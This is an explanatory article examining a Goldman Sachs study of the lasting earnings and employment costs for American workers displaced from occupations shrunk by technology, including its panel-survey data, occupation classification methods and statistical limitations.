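# How Goldman Sachs Measured the Lasting Costs of Losing a Job to Technology

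## What the study asked and what it reported

In labour economics, displacement means losing a job because the employer lays the worker off, closes the workplace or abolishes the position. It does not include quitting or being dismissed for misconduct. Many displaced workers find another job within months, but some of them still earn less for years or are repeatedly out of work again. Economists call this lasting harm scarring.

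On 6 April 2026, two economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, published a research note on scarring, the lasting harm from job loss, among American workers in occupations that new technology was shrinking. They asked whether losing a job in such an occupation hurts workers more than losing one elsewhere, and for how long. They followed more than 20,000 people using two federal surveys that interview the same people repeatedly over many years.

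Goldman's note seems to have reached the public only through the press. The fullest account is Lichtenberg's Fortune article, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (2026), which quotes the main ten-year result word for word. Sor's Business Insider article, *Goldman says AI disruption will have a 'scarring effect'* (2026), and Wallace's CNN article, *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment*, quote other passages. Yahoo Finance's *Goldman Sachs' Blunt Warning To Laid-Off Tech Workers* (2026) quotes the sentence on job search and pay, as does HR Grapevine (2026), a trade publication. The accounts agree on most of the numbers. None of them gives margins of error, so readers cannot tell from them how precise the estimates are.

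### The terms

Mei and Rindels define a technology-disrupted occupation as one of those with the steepest technology-driven fall in employment in a given decade since 1980, and a technology-displaced worker as anyone displaced from such an occupation. The label depends on the occupation, not the cause of the particular layoff, so a clerk in a shrinking clerical occupation counts as technology-displaced even if the employer went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to computers. It covers workers in any industry, although Yahoo Finance and HR Grapevine both presented the results as a warning to tech workers.

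The study compares workers who lost jobs in shrinking occupations with two comparison groups, whose later records give some idea of how things would have gone otherwise. The first group, other displaced workers, lost jobs in more stable occupations, so this comparison measures the additional effect of losing a job in a shrinking occupation. The second group, never-displaced workers, has no recorded displacement, so this comparison also includes the effect of the job loss itself.

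Real earnings are earnings adjusted for inflation. If a worker's pay rises by 3% in a year when prices also rise by 3%, real earnings have not grown.

Goldman's ten-year results are in percentage points, which are easy to confuse with per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that the real earnings of never-displaced workers grow by 30% over a decade. Growth 10 percentage points lower would be 20%, while growth 10 per cent lower would be 27%. Wilkins, in *People Who Lose Their Job to AI Are in for a World*, an article for the technology site Futurism, reported Goldman's figure as growth "nearly 10 percent slower", which in this example would shrink the gap to less than a third of its size.

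Wilkins also objects to the word "scarring" because it makes the harm sound natural, when severance pay, work placement programmes and other policy choices affect how much a layoff harms workers. This doesn't affect the measurements, but it is a reason to read them as averages under the policies American workers lived with, rather than as a fixed effect of new technology.

### The headline results

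| Outcome for technology-displaced workers | Result | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to find a new job | About one month longer | Other displaced workers |
| Real earnings on re-employment | A loss of more than 3%, against a negligible loss | Other displaced workers |
| Growth in real earnings over the ten years after the job loss | Nearly 10 percentage points less | Never-displaced workers |
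| Growth in real earnings over the ten years after the job loss | 5 percentage points less | Other displaced workers |
| Risk of another spell of unemployment | Higher for ten years; press accounts give no size | Other displaced workers (implied) |

Two of these rows need clarification. For the ten-year result, Wallace describes a gap in the level of earnings a decade after the job loss, but the sentence Lichtenberg quotes from the note is about earnings growth. The two measures differ if the groups started on different pay. For repeat unemployment, Sor reports a higher risk without naming a comparison group. Lichtenberg writes that the gap with other displaced workers widens in recessions, which implies that they are the comparison group.

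The note also covered wealth, home ownership and marriage, and broke the results down by age, education, the state of the economy and whether the worker retrained.

### Earlier technologies, not generative AI

Mei and Rindels studied occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted and used them to draw inferences about AI. They did not identify any worker in their data as having lost a job to generative AI, the kind of system that produces text, images or code, though many of the headlines on the note were about AI.

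A study published in April 2026 can include ten full years of earnings only for people who lost their jobs by early 2016. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, so the long-run figures almost certainly do not measure job losses caused by generative AI. Goldman did not provide evidence on people displaced from AI-exposed jobs, those with many tasks that current AI could perform or assist with, until October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

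Mei and Rindels wrote that the patterns suggest AI-driven displacement "could impose lasting costs on affected workers". Some retellings dropped the "could". On 7 April the study appeared in a public monitor of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The entry, *AI-Driven Job Displacement Causes Lasting Socioeconomic Harm in the US* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, describes the results as harm that AI systems have already "directly caused". (The page carries a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views.) This misreads the study. If the results hold up, they describe what followed from earlier waves of automation, and they apply to AI only as far as AI resembles those waves.

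It is still unclear how closely AI resembles earlier software. Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT, discussed this on a Goldman Sachs podcast recorded in June 2026. Thompson argued that a spreadsheet or a database does a narrow job almost perfectly, while AI can attempt far more kinds of task but gets fewer of them entirely right. That breadth could put more occupations at risk than earlier software did, although AI's unreliability makes it harder for an employer to leave a whole process to it unsupervised. Thompson did see one similarity to the 1980s, when firms automated only a fraction of the routine tasks that computers could in principle have taken over. Thompson expects the adoption of AI to lag well behind its capabilities too.

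### Why Goldman asked: its forecasts of displacement

Goldman had already forecast how many people AI would displace before the scarring note came out. In August 2025, Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the bank's global economics team, and the economist Sarah Dong estimated that wide adoption of AI could displace 6% to 7% of the US workforce, within a range of 3% to 14% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), published less than three weeks before the scarring note, gave the same 6% to 7% estimate, over a transition of about ten years. Wallace puts that at about 11 million people.

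The forecast assumes that AI will raise labour productivity by 15% once firms have fully adopted it, and multiplies that gain by a historical estimate of how many jobs have disappeared for each point of productivity that technology added. Goldman also expected unemployment to peak only about 0.6 percentage points higher than it otherwise would, which Fortune (2026) reported in January as roughly a million more people out of work.

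Eleven million workers could be displaced while the number of unemployed rises by one million, because the job losses are spread over a decade and most people who lose a job find another. The unemployment rate would therefore not show most of what happened to them. A bookkeeper who loses a job, searches for four months and then takes a lower-paid one counts as employed from that day on. If the lower pay lasts for ten years, only a study that follows the same person for ten years will find it. Mei and Rindels set out to fill this gap in the forecast.

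Goldman has since raised its estimate of the share of workers displaced to about 9%. On the June podcast, Briggs spoke of 15 million workers being displaced over ten years and expected the economy to create more than enough jobs to reemploy them. In a note of 22 October, Briggs wrote that the AI transition could displace up to 9% of workers, with slower hiring reducing employment by a further 3%.

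The productivity assumption stayed at 15%, so the increase in the forecast must come from a higher estimate of displacement for each 1% of productivity. 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, a Chinese-language report on the October note, writes that for each 1% technology has added to productivity in the past, the share of workers leaving or losing their jobs has risen by a cumulative 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, and the hiring rate has fallen by about 0.2 points. At those rates, a 15% productivity gain would raise the share leaving or losing their jobs by up to 9 points and lower the hiring rate by about 3 points. The older forecast of 6% to 7% implies between 0.4 and 0.5 points of displacement for each 1% of productivity. The Miami Herald attributed the change to a revised method, which counts everyone whom employers push out as they automate, not just those who are already unemployed. On that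 account, the higher number reflects a broader definition more than evidence that AI is displacing people faster.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gave a lower forecast on the same podcast, saying that job losses over the next five years would come to less than 2% to 4%. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because Acemoglu subtracted the jobs that AI helps to create, while Briggs's 9% is a gross figure that includes people who soon find new work.

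Even the gross figure of 15 million workers displaced over a decade is modest compared with the ordinary turnover of American jobs. Briggs estimated that about 30 million jobs are created and 29 million destroyed every year. The displaced workers average 1.5 million a year, about a twentieth of the jobs usually destroyed. Goldman would have had little reason to single these workers out if they had fared no worse than anyone else who loses a job. The comparison with other displaced workers is therefore important, and it showed the smaller of the study's two ten-year gaps.

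### The separate estimate of 16,000 jobs a month

On the day the scarring note appeared, the press also reported separate Goldman research by the economist Elsie Peng, which is easy to confuse with the note. Peng estimated how much AI was already slowing American job growth. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, Peng found that over the past year AI had eliminated about 25,000 jobs a month where it could replace workers and added about 9,000 a month where it made them more productive, a net loss of 16,000.

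Peng estimated the number of those jobs indirectly. Peng scored occupations for how readily AI could replace the people in them and how much it could assist them, then used a regression, a statistical method for relating one quantity to others, to infer the effect on employment. *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026), Goldman Sachs' own summary, adds that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. According to the summary, Peng thinks the true reduction in employment is smaller because the estimate does not fully capture hiring to build data centres, or the extra demand for labour that comes when AI raises productivity and incomes.

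Peng's estimate therefore concerns the number of jobs in the economy now, which falls as much when an employer never fills a post as when it lays someone off. Mei and Rindels measured what happened over many years to people who had lost jobs, most of them long before generative AI existed. Neither result can confirm or refute the other. Fortune covered both that afternoon, reporting in one story that Generation Z was "taking the brunt" and in the other that Generation Z "isn't the most at risk". Both can be true, since young people may find it harder to get or keep a job and still recover better than older people after losing one.

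Goldman has also revised the monthly figure, which had fallen to about 11,000 by June (Fortune, 2026). The bank keeps a running tally of layoffs that companies attribute to AI, which stood at 136,000 after April's announcements. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that it had reached 208,000 after October's. The tally depends on the reasons employers choose to give, and it doesn't track how the workers fared afterwards.

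## The two panel surveys that followed workers for decades

Mei and Rindels took their data from the National Longitudinal Surveys, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics sponsors. These are panel surveys, meaning they interview the same people repeatedly. Lichtenberg describes one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another born in the 1980s. These match the groups in two of the surveys, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 (NLSY79) and the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997 (NLSY97).

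### The two cohorts

The figures below for the older cohort come from the National Longitudinal Surveys, and those for the younger cohort come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Market Experience, Education, Partner Status, and Health for those Born 1980-1984*.

| | NLSY79 | NLSY97 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of birth | 1957–64 | 1980–84 |
| First interviews | 1979 | 1997 |
| People in the first round | 12,686 | 8,984 |
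| Frequency of interviews | Yearly to 1994, then every two years | Yearly to 2011, then every two years |
| Latest round available in April 2026 | Round 30 (2022) | Round 21 (2023–24) |
| People who took part in that round | 6,413 | 6,569 |
| Share of eligible members who took part | 64% | 73% |

Both samples deliberately include more Black and Hispanic people than their share of the population. Analysts weight the answers to represent everyone in each survey's age range who was living in the United States when that survey began. The results don't cover people who immigrated later.

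The first rounds of the two surveys included 21,670 people in total, which fits Goldman's "more than 20,000". But funding cuts ended interviews with 1,079 members of a special military sample after 1984, and with 1,643 economically disadvantaged members who were neither Black nor Hispanic after 1990, according to the National Longitudinal Surveys' *Retention vs. Response Rate*. Without these two groups, the total is 18,948, so Goldman's figure seems to include some people whose records stop too early to show much of the decade after a job loss.

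The release dates also limit how recent the job losses can be. The National Longitudinal Surveys' *Latest Information from the NLS* lists 23 January 2026 as the release date of the NLSY97 round in the table, ten weeks before Goldman's note. The next NLSY79 round came out on 12 November, seven months after the note. Mei and Rindels could therefore follow the older cohort to about 2022 and the younger one to 2024 at the latest. To be followed for ten full years, a worker must have lost the job by about 2012 in the older cohort or 2014 in the younger.

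### How a layoff enters the record

Suppose a member of the NLSY79, born in 1960, is working as a typist for an insurance company when she is interviewed in 1989. According to 赵, typists are among the 25 technology-disrupted occupations that Goldman listed in October 2026. In the 1989 interview, she answers questions about her job, including when she joined the company, her hours, her pay and what work she does. Survey staff use her description of the work to assign it a Census Bureau occupation code.

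The insurer lays her off on 12 January 1990. The interviewer returns that summer with a list of the employers she named last time and asks about each one. She gives the date she stopped work and says she was laid off. A researcher can then use that reason to classify her as a displaced worker, and her occupation code to classify her as displaced by technology.

On Monday 4 June she starts work as a hotel receptionist, and the interviewer asks the same questions about that job. She was out of work for 20 weeks. Suppose she spent the first six caring for a parent and the other 14 looking for a job. The National Longitudinal Surveys' *Work History Data* explains how staff enter such a gap in a week-by-week record that starts in January 1978. They know how many weeks she searched but not which ones, so they place the 14 weeks of unemployment in the middle, with about three weeks outside the labour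 force on either side. The record then shows the correct number of weeks of unemployment, but some of them are in the wrong place. This has little effect on a comparison of how long people took to find work, such as Goldman's one-month difference, because she reported the dates when the gap started and ended.

If a respondent remembers the month and year of a date but not the day, the program that builds the record uses the 15th. If she can't remember the month or the year, the program can't assign the affected weeks to any status.

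The National Longitudinal Surveys' *Jobs & Employers* explains that a job in these surveys means an employer, so a person who changes duties within one company still has the same job. If the insurer had closed its typing pool and moved the typist to the claims desk, she would not have counted as displaced, even though technology had abolished her position. She could have ended up in the never-displaced comparison group. If the insurer had instead laid her off temporarily, and she still considered herself attached to it and later went back, the time away would appear as a gap within the job. Researchers have to decide whether to count such gaps, and the press accounts do not report what Mei and Rindels decided.

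The study's other outcomes come from the rest of the typist's record. Interviewers ask about marriage, savings, debts and other assets. *Selected NLSY79 Main Youth Variables by Survey Year* lists questions in almost every round about vocational training outside regular school, including its type, its length and whether the person finished it. A researcher can therefore see whether she retrained after January 1990.

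Her record contains much less about the tasks she did at work. NLSY79 interviewers did not ask people directly how much of their work consisted of short, repetitive tasks, or how often they solved problems, until 2016. A researcher studying a layoff in 1990 must infer the worker's tasks from her occupation code, and any error in that code carries over into the description of her work.

### What repeated interviews add

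A one-off survey in 1995 would have recorded an employed hotel receptionist. It could have included questions about past layoffs, but she would have had to recall her pay at the insurer from five years earlier. In the panel, she reported her 1989 earnings in 1990. The researcher can compare them with her later earnings and check whether her pay was already falling before the layoff.

Even so, the earnings record for the ten years that follow has gaps. The question on annual earnings covers the previous calendar year, so when interviews moved to every second year after 1994, the survey stopped collecting annual earnings for every other year. The typist's interviews in 1996, 1998, 2000 and 2002 cover 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2001, which leaves no annual figure for 2000, ten years after her layoff. A researcher can use a neighbouring year or estimate the missing one from her hourly pay and weeks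 of work. The press accounts do not report which method Goldman used.

A panel is most useful for studying repeat unemployment. The official monthly survey of households shows who is out of work at a given time, but it cannot follow one person through several spells over a lifetime. The NLSY79 can, and it shows that repeated spells are common. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *NLS FAQs*, members of the older cohort had an average of 5.9 spells of unemployment between the ages of 18 and 56. College graduates averaged 4.4, and people who had not finished high school averaged 8.1. Nearly half of the average person's spells came before age 25.

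If the typist is unemployed again in 1994, that alone doesn't show scarring, because many people of her age and education become unemployed without ever being laid off. Goldman's result on repeat unemployment therefore needs a comparison group of similar people.

### Who is missing

Neither survey includes anyone born from 1965 to 1979, which leaves a 15-year gap in the middle of the birth years studied. Although the study covers four decades, it therefore has no data on how losing a job affected people who turned 30 to 44 in the recession year of 2009.

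The data also cover a narrow range of ages in each decade. The oldest members of the NLSY79 turned 28 in 1985, so the data leave out people who lost jobs to early office computing late in their careers, such as a 50-year-old typesetter replaced by computers that year. In the 1990s, everyone in the data was between 25 and 42, apart from a few working teenagers in the younger cohort.

The workers' youth probably affects the size of the estimates. Kletzer and Fairlie (2003), in *The Long-Term Costs of Job Displacement for Young Adult Workers*, used the older cohort to measure what displacement cost people early in their careers. Earnings losses were large for the first three years and then narrowed considerably. Five years after losing their jobs, men earned 9% less than they would otherwise have been expected to earn. Other researchers had found longer-lasting losses among more mature workers.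 If older workers take longer to recover, a panel with none in the 1980s and 1990s will understate the average harm from displacement in those decades. The effect on the gap between technology-displaced and other displaced workers is less clear, since both groups were young.

Every later-career job loss with a full ten years of follow-up comes from the older cohort. Members of the younger cohort must have lost a job by about 2014 to have that much follow-up, and the oldest of them turned 34 that year. The later-career losses in the older cohort happened by about 2012, when its oldest members turned 55. It is therefore hard for any comparison of younger and older job losers to separate the effect of age from the effect of belonging to a particular generation.

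Neither survey includes people starting work now. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is preparing another cohort, the NLSY27, and has sought approval for a trial with about 800 people who were aged 11 to 16 at the end of 2025. Even if that survey goes ahead, it will take many years to collect data on a decade of earnings after a job loss.

### Missed interviews, memory and coding

By 2022, more than a third of the eligible members of the NLSY79 were no longer taking part. Of the 3,551 people who missed that year's round, 1,605 had refused and 1,348 had died, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sample Retention and Reasons for Non‐Interview*. Only 42.5% had answered all 29 rounds up to 2020.

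Less information was lost than these figures suggest. When someone returns after missing several rounds, the interviewer asks about the whole period since the last interview. A person who took part in 1984 and not again until 1989 still has a complete work history for the years between, though it relies on five years of memory. Retention was also much better in the earlier decades, at about 90% in 1993 and 81% in 2000, so the survey covers the decade after the typist's layoff fairly well. Someone who lost a job in 2008 was more likely to drop out of the data within ten years.

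Attrition biases the results if the people who leave a survey differ from those who stay. If workers whose careers went badly after a layoff are more likely to move, change their telephone number or refuse another interview, the displaced workers who remain will have done better than displaced workers as a whole, and the estimated lasting cost of losing a job will be too low. Weights can correct for this only to the extent that the people who stay resemble those who left. The bias affects comparisons with never-displaced workers more than comparisons between two groups of displaced workers, because both displaced groups may drop out for similar reasons.

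The surveys rely on workers alone to say why they left a job. Someone fired for poor performance may prefer to report a layoff. Someone who quit a month before the office closed does not count as displaced, even if they left because of the coming closure. The National Longitudinal Surveys' *Work Experience* acknowledges inconsistencies in people's employment histories but says that they have not been a major problem. That assessment covers the completeness of work histories but not whether people give the true reason for leaving.

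Earnings are also self-reported, although few people withhold them entirely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997* reports that, in the round that began in 2019, interviewers asked 5,747 people for their 2018 earnings from work, and 335 gave no exact amount. The interviewers then asked those 335 to pick a range, and only 58 still gave no answer, about 1% of the original group. An approximate answer is much better than none, but it can hide small changes in pay that tax or payroll records would show.

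Errors in occupation codes are more worrying for this study because the codes determine which group each worker is in. The National Longitudinal Surveys warn users that miscoding in the industry data makes some apparent moves between industries unreliable. Occupation codes also depend on how people describe their work, so they probably have a similar weakness. If staff code the typist as a secretary, an occupation that is not on Goldman's October list, she moves from the technology-displaced group to the other displaced workers. Random mistakes like this make the two groups more alike and shrink the measured gap between them, so they may have made Goldman's 5-point difference too small.

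The same mistakes can have the opposite effect on measures of job switching. A worker who does identical work for two employers may receive different codes and appear to have changed occupation. This error could affect the study's results on occupational downgrading (moving into more routine and less skilled work).

### How many job losers the estimate needs

Most of the more than 20,000 people in the sample never lost a job in a shrinking occupation. The precision of the 5-point gap depends mainly on how many did, and the press accounts do not include that number.

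An example with assumed numbers shows how much it matters. Let the standard deviation of ten-year earnings growth, a measure of how widely individual workers differ, be 50 percentage points in both groups. The standard error of the difference between the two averages, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate from the true value, is then

$$50 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_T} + \frac{1}{n_O}}$$

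where $n_T$ is the number of technology-displaced workers and $n_O$ the number of other displaced workers.

With 1,000 technology-displaced workers and 5,000 other displaced workers, the standard error of the gap between the two groups is about 1.7 points. A measured gap of 5 points would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 8.4 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

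With 150 and 850 workers, the standard error rises to about 4.4 points and the interval runs from about −3.7 to 13.7. If the two groups really had the same earnings growth, a gap of at least 5 points in either direction would turn up about a quarter of the time. Adding more of the other displaced workers would hardly help, because with only 150 technology-displaced workers the standard error would stay above 4 points no matter how many others were added.

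The evidence for the 10-point gap with never-displaced workers would be stronger. With 150 technology-displaced and, say, 5,000 never-displaced workers, the standard error would be about 4.1 points, less than half the gap. A small sample could therefore provide good evidence that technology-displaced workers fell behind people who kept their jobs, but weak evidence that they fell behind other job losers.

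The standard errors are probably somewhat larger than this simple formula gives, because survey weights count some people more heavily than others. Dividing the job losers by age, education or the state of the economy makes each group smaller still. If 1,000 technology-displaced workers and 5,000 others each split evenly into two age groups, the standard error of the gap within each age group rises from 1.7 to about 2.4 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is about 3.5 points.

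## How occupations disrupted by technology were identified

Lichtenberg reports that Mei and Rindels looked for the occupations with the steepest technology-driven falls in employment in each decade since 1980. Wallace writes more loosely of occupations "usurped by various technological innovations". *When tech replaces jobs the fallout can lasts years*, a short summary for personnel executives, describes them as "shrinking, routine-heavy roles", meaning that much of the work followed set rules, and the comparison occupations as "steadier or growing".

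The press accounts don't include the list of occupations, the source of the employment figures, how far employment had to fall for an occupation to count as disrupted, or how Goldman Sachs separated technology from other causes.

The employment figures almost certainly came from outside the two panel surveys. The surveys' 21,670 participants would average about 66 per occupation across some 330 occupations, and all came from two narrow age groups. Economists usually count the workers in each occupation using the census taken every ten years and the Census Bureau's large household surveys.

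The missing cut-off matters more. A strict cut-off would select occupations where technology plausibly explains most job losses, but few people in the panels would have lost such jobs, so the estimates would be imprecise. A looser one would add more people, but many would have lost jobs in occupations that had barely shrunk. It is also unclear where Mei and Rindels put occupations that just missed the cut-off. If they put them in the comparison group of other displaced workers, some of that group had lost jobs to technology too.

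### Measuring the fall in employment

To measure how much an occupation has shrunk, economists need to count it at two dates. The counts can be hard to compare because the Census Bureau revises its list of occupations for each census. Suppose the bureau counts 400,000 typists in one census, then moves the 100,000 who mainly lay out documents into a new category. The count of typists drops by 25% even though nobody has lost a job.

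Researchers match old and new lists of occupations by taking a sample of people whose jobs have codes from both, which shows where the members of each old category ended up. They then merge categories until both lists have the same ones. The economist David Dorn built a widely used version with about 330 occupations. Merging loses detail, since a combined category may include both a job that technology eliminated and one it didn't affect.

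The ranking also depends on whether the economist measures the fall as a percentage or as a number of jobs. An occupation that shrinks from 20,000 people to 10,000 loses half its jobs, while one that shrinks from 2 million to 1.8 million loses a tenth. The smaller occupation ranks first by percentage, although the larger one loses 20 times as many jobs.

A ranking also produces a list of "steepest" falls even in a decade when occupations change little. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that the mix of American occupations was more stable from 1990 to 2017 than in any other period in nearly 150 years. Agriculture's share of workers fell from 40% at the start of the twentieth century to less than 2% now, and changes since 1980 have been modest by comparison. The occupations at the top of Goldman's ranking may still have shrunk a great deal, but most of the labour market was changing slowly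 at the time. Workers leaving them had more stable occupations to move into than in a period of wider upheaval.

### Separating technology from other causes

An occupation can shrink because of imports, offshoring (moving work to another country) or weak demand. One common check is to ask whether the industries that employ the occupation shrank, or whether they kept going with fewer people in that occupation. For an occupation with employment $E$,

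$$\Delta E = \sum_i \bar{s}_i\,\Delta N_i + \sum_i \bar{N}_i\,\Delta s_i$$

where $N_i$ is total employment in industry $i$, $s_i$ is the occupation's share of it, $\Delta$ means the change over the decade, and a bar means the average of the start and the end. The first sum is the part of the change that comes from industries growing or shrinking, and the second is the part that comes from industries using more or fewer of these workers.

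Here is the calculation for two occupations, with made-up figures and one industry each.

| | Typists in insurance | Sewing machine operators in clothing factories |
|---|---|---|
| Industry employment | 100,000, then 110,000 | 100,000, then 60,000 |
| Occupation's share of the industry | 8%, then 3% | 40%, then 38% |
| Jobs in the occupation | 8,000, then 3,300 | 40,000, then 22,800 |
| Change due to the industry's size | +550 | −15,600 |
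| Change due to the occupation's share | −5,250 | −1,600 |

The insurance industry grew while employing far fewer typists, as one would expect if word processors had replaced them. About nine-tenths of the fall in sewing jobs came from the decline of the clothing industry, so imports are a more likely cause than technology.

This check can count job losses that technology did not cause and miss some that it did. If an insurer sends its typing to a contractor abroad, typists' share of its workforce falls, just as it would if the insurer bought word processors. Digital cameras shrank the whole photo-processing industry, so the calculation would attribute the lost jobs to the industry's decline, even though technology caused that decline.

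Weak demand is especially hard to separate from technology because the two often reduce employment together. Lichtenberg reports that, in Briggs's data, the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady in expansions and dropped in downturns. A firm may lay off clerks because sales have fallen, then never replace them because software can do the work. Comparing employment over a full decade helps because demand usually recovers in that time.

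### Scoring how routine an occupation is

Economists also look at what people in an occupation do. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane introduced the standard approach in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, and make people more productive in analysis and in dealing with others. To test this, they used five ratings from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* to represent different kinds of task. US Department of Labor examiners had rated thousands of jobs for this handbook on the abilities they required.

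| Rating in the handbook | Kind of task |
|---|---|
| Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | Routine, mental |
| Finger dexterity | Routine, manual |
| Mathematics required | Analytical |
| Directing, controlling and planning activities | Interpersonal |
| Coordination of eye, hand and foot | Non-routine, manual |

They averaged the ratings of the detailed jobs within each census occupation to give the occupation a score for each kind of task.

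In a 2013 paper on the growth of low-skill service jobs, Autor and Dorn combined these scores into a single index. They averaged the two routine scores to get $R$, averaged the analytical and interpersonal scores to get an abstract score $A$, and used the remaining score as a manual score $M$. Their index of routine task intensity is

$$\text{RTI} = \ln R - \ln A - \ln M$$

Suppose typists score 8 for routine tasks, 2 for abstract tasks and 1 for manual tasks. Their index is $\ln 8 - \ln 2 - \ln 1$, or about 1.4. A manager who scores 2 for routine, 8 for abstract and 1 for manual tasks gets −1.4. A lorry driver with scores of 3, 1 and 6 gets −0.7, because driving depends on coordination that early computers could not replace. Autor and Dorn ranked occupations by this index and classed those at the top, which together made up a third of employment in 1980, as routine.

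An economist could build a list like Goldman's by choosing occupations that are in that routine third and also had some of the steepest falls in employment. Goldman's economists discussed the "abstract content" of workers' later jobs, so they probably had scores of this kind. The press accounts do not report whether they used those scores to choose the occupations.

The ratings predate most of the declines, so those declines could not have influenced them. But a high score shows only that computers might be able to take over the work. Sewing machine operators score highly for finger dexterity and would probably count as routine, even if they lost their jobs to imports. Work that follows explicit rules is also easier to explain to a contractor abroad, so routine scores do little to separate technology from offshoring. Other researchers have linked occupations to particular inventions by matching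 the wording of patents to descriptions of the occupations' tasks.

### The 25 occupations in the October note

In Goldman's note of 22 October 2026, Briggs chose 25 occupations in which a known technology had replaced much of the work. 赵 lists all 25 and names the technology for six.

| Occupation | Technology |
|---|---|
| Photo processors | Digital photography |
| Proofreaders | Word processors, spelling and grammar checkers |
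| File clerks | Electronic document systems |
| Meter readers | Smart meters that send readings remotely |
| Travel agents | Online booking |
| Bank tellers | Cash machines and mobile banking |

Twelve of the other 19 occupations are clerical: typists, telephone operators, data-entry workers, bookkeepers, order clerks, payroll clerks, shipping clerks, mail sorters, bill collectors, dispatchers, computer operators and office machine operators. Three are in printing (typesetters, prepress technicians and bookbinders), and the last four are cashiers, dockworkers, film projectionists and insurance underwriters.

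Zhao at one point calls the disrupted occupations the most vulnerable to AI, but most of the examples involve much older technologies. Lichtenberg describes the occupations as ones that "past technology upended".

Naming a technology solves the problem with photo processors, whose industry disappeared along with their jobs. It can also identify work that isn't especially routine, such as an insurance underwriter's analysis of risk. But this approach relies on judgement. Another economist might leave out dispatchers or add secretaries, and would also have to decide when each technology arrived, which is hard to determine for cash machines. Nothing indicates that Mei and Rindels used the same 25 occupations in April, so the October results are only a rough guide to the occupations in the scarring study.

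Employment in the 25 occupations fell by an average of about 25% in the five years after the technology arrived. Photo processors lost the most, almost 60% of their jobs. Occupations also lost about another 4% of their jobs for each percentage point rise in the national unemployment rate, so some of the average fall may reflect recessions as well as technology.

Briggs chose occupations where technology had reduced the demand for labour most, so the 25% figure is not typical of a new technology's effect on an occupation. According to 赵, Goldman presents it as close to an upper bound for the jobs that AI affects most.

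An occupation can shrink because more people leave it or because employers hire fewer replacements. Briggs found that the separation rate, the share of workers who leave their jobs in a year, rose in 19 of the 25 occupations, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The hiring rate fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points. In 17 of the 25, changes in separations contributed more to the fall in employment than changes in hiring.

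If an occupation normally hires and loses 20% of its workers each year, a rise in separations to 23.8% and a fall in hiring to 19.3% would shrink employment by 4.5% a year, or about 21% over five years. This is close to the 25% average, but the comparison is rough because Briggs seems to have averaged the rise in separations only over occupations where separations rose, and likewise for the fall in hiring.

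Briggs's figures suggest that many workers left their jobs. This matters for the scarring study because if employers had only stopped hiring typists and waited for the existing ones to retire, few typists would have lost their jobs, and there would be little scarring to measure. The figures don't show how many workers were laid off, because separations also include people who quit.

### How many of these job losers lost work to technology

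Even in the example above, most separations would have happened without the new technology. Some layoffs would have too, but Mei and Rindels counted all the laid-off workers as displaced by technology.

If technology caused only some of the job losses in the group, the average for the group understates the harm to the people it did affect. Let $p$ be the share of technology-displaced workers who really lost their jobs to technology, and $g$ the amount by which their ten-year earnings growth fell short of that of other displaced workers. If the rest of the group fared just like other displaced workers, the measured gap is

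$$\text{measured gap} = p \times g + (1 - p) \times 0 = p\,g$$

If the measured gap is 5 percentage points and $p = 0.6$, then $g$ is $5 / 0.6$, or about 8.3 points. Other displaced workers were about 5 points behind never-displaced workers, so the people who really lost work to technology would be about 13.3 points behind never-displaced workers, rather than 10.

The 60% is an assumption, but the October figures give some idea of whether it is plausible. Suppose employers lay off 2.5% of an occupation's workers in an ordinary year, and a new technology causes another 3.8% to leave, all through layoffs. Technology then accounts for 3.8 of every 6.3 layoffs, or 60%. If half of those extra workers quit instead, the share falls to 43%, and the same 5-point gap implies a gap of 11.6 points for workers laid off because of technology.

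The assumption that everyone else in the group fared like other displaced workers is harder to defend. A typist whose employer went bankrupt in 1990 still had to look for work when other firms were cutting typing jobs. If the other 40%, people like her, fell 3 points behind other displaced workers, the gap for the 60% who lost work to technology would be $(5 - 0.4 \times 3) / 0.6$, or about 6.3 points.

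The comparison group may also be misclassified, because some of its workers may have lost their jobs to technology. If technology caused 10% of the job losses in that group and did the same harm, the measured gap would be $(0.6 - 0.1) \times g$ and $g$ would be 10 points, again assuming that the rest of both groups fared alike. The cost of losing a job specifically to technology is therefore probably higher than the 5-point figure, but how much higher depends on shares that nobody has reported.

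### Choosing occupations by their later decline

Another weakness of the rule could make the measured gap too large. If the economists ranked occupations by how far employment fell over a whole decade, they used information that nobody had when many of the layoffs happened. They would have needed figures up to the end of the 1990s to classify a typist who lost her job in January 1990 by that decade's fall in typing jobs.

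A ranking by decline also tends to pick out occupations that had bad luck. For example, 100 occupations might each lose 10% of their jobs to technology over a decade, while other events, such as the failure of a large employer or a change in fashion, add or subtract a random amount with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The ten occupations with the steepest falls would then lose about 36% of their jobs on average, with technology accounting for only 10 points and bad luck for the other 26.

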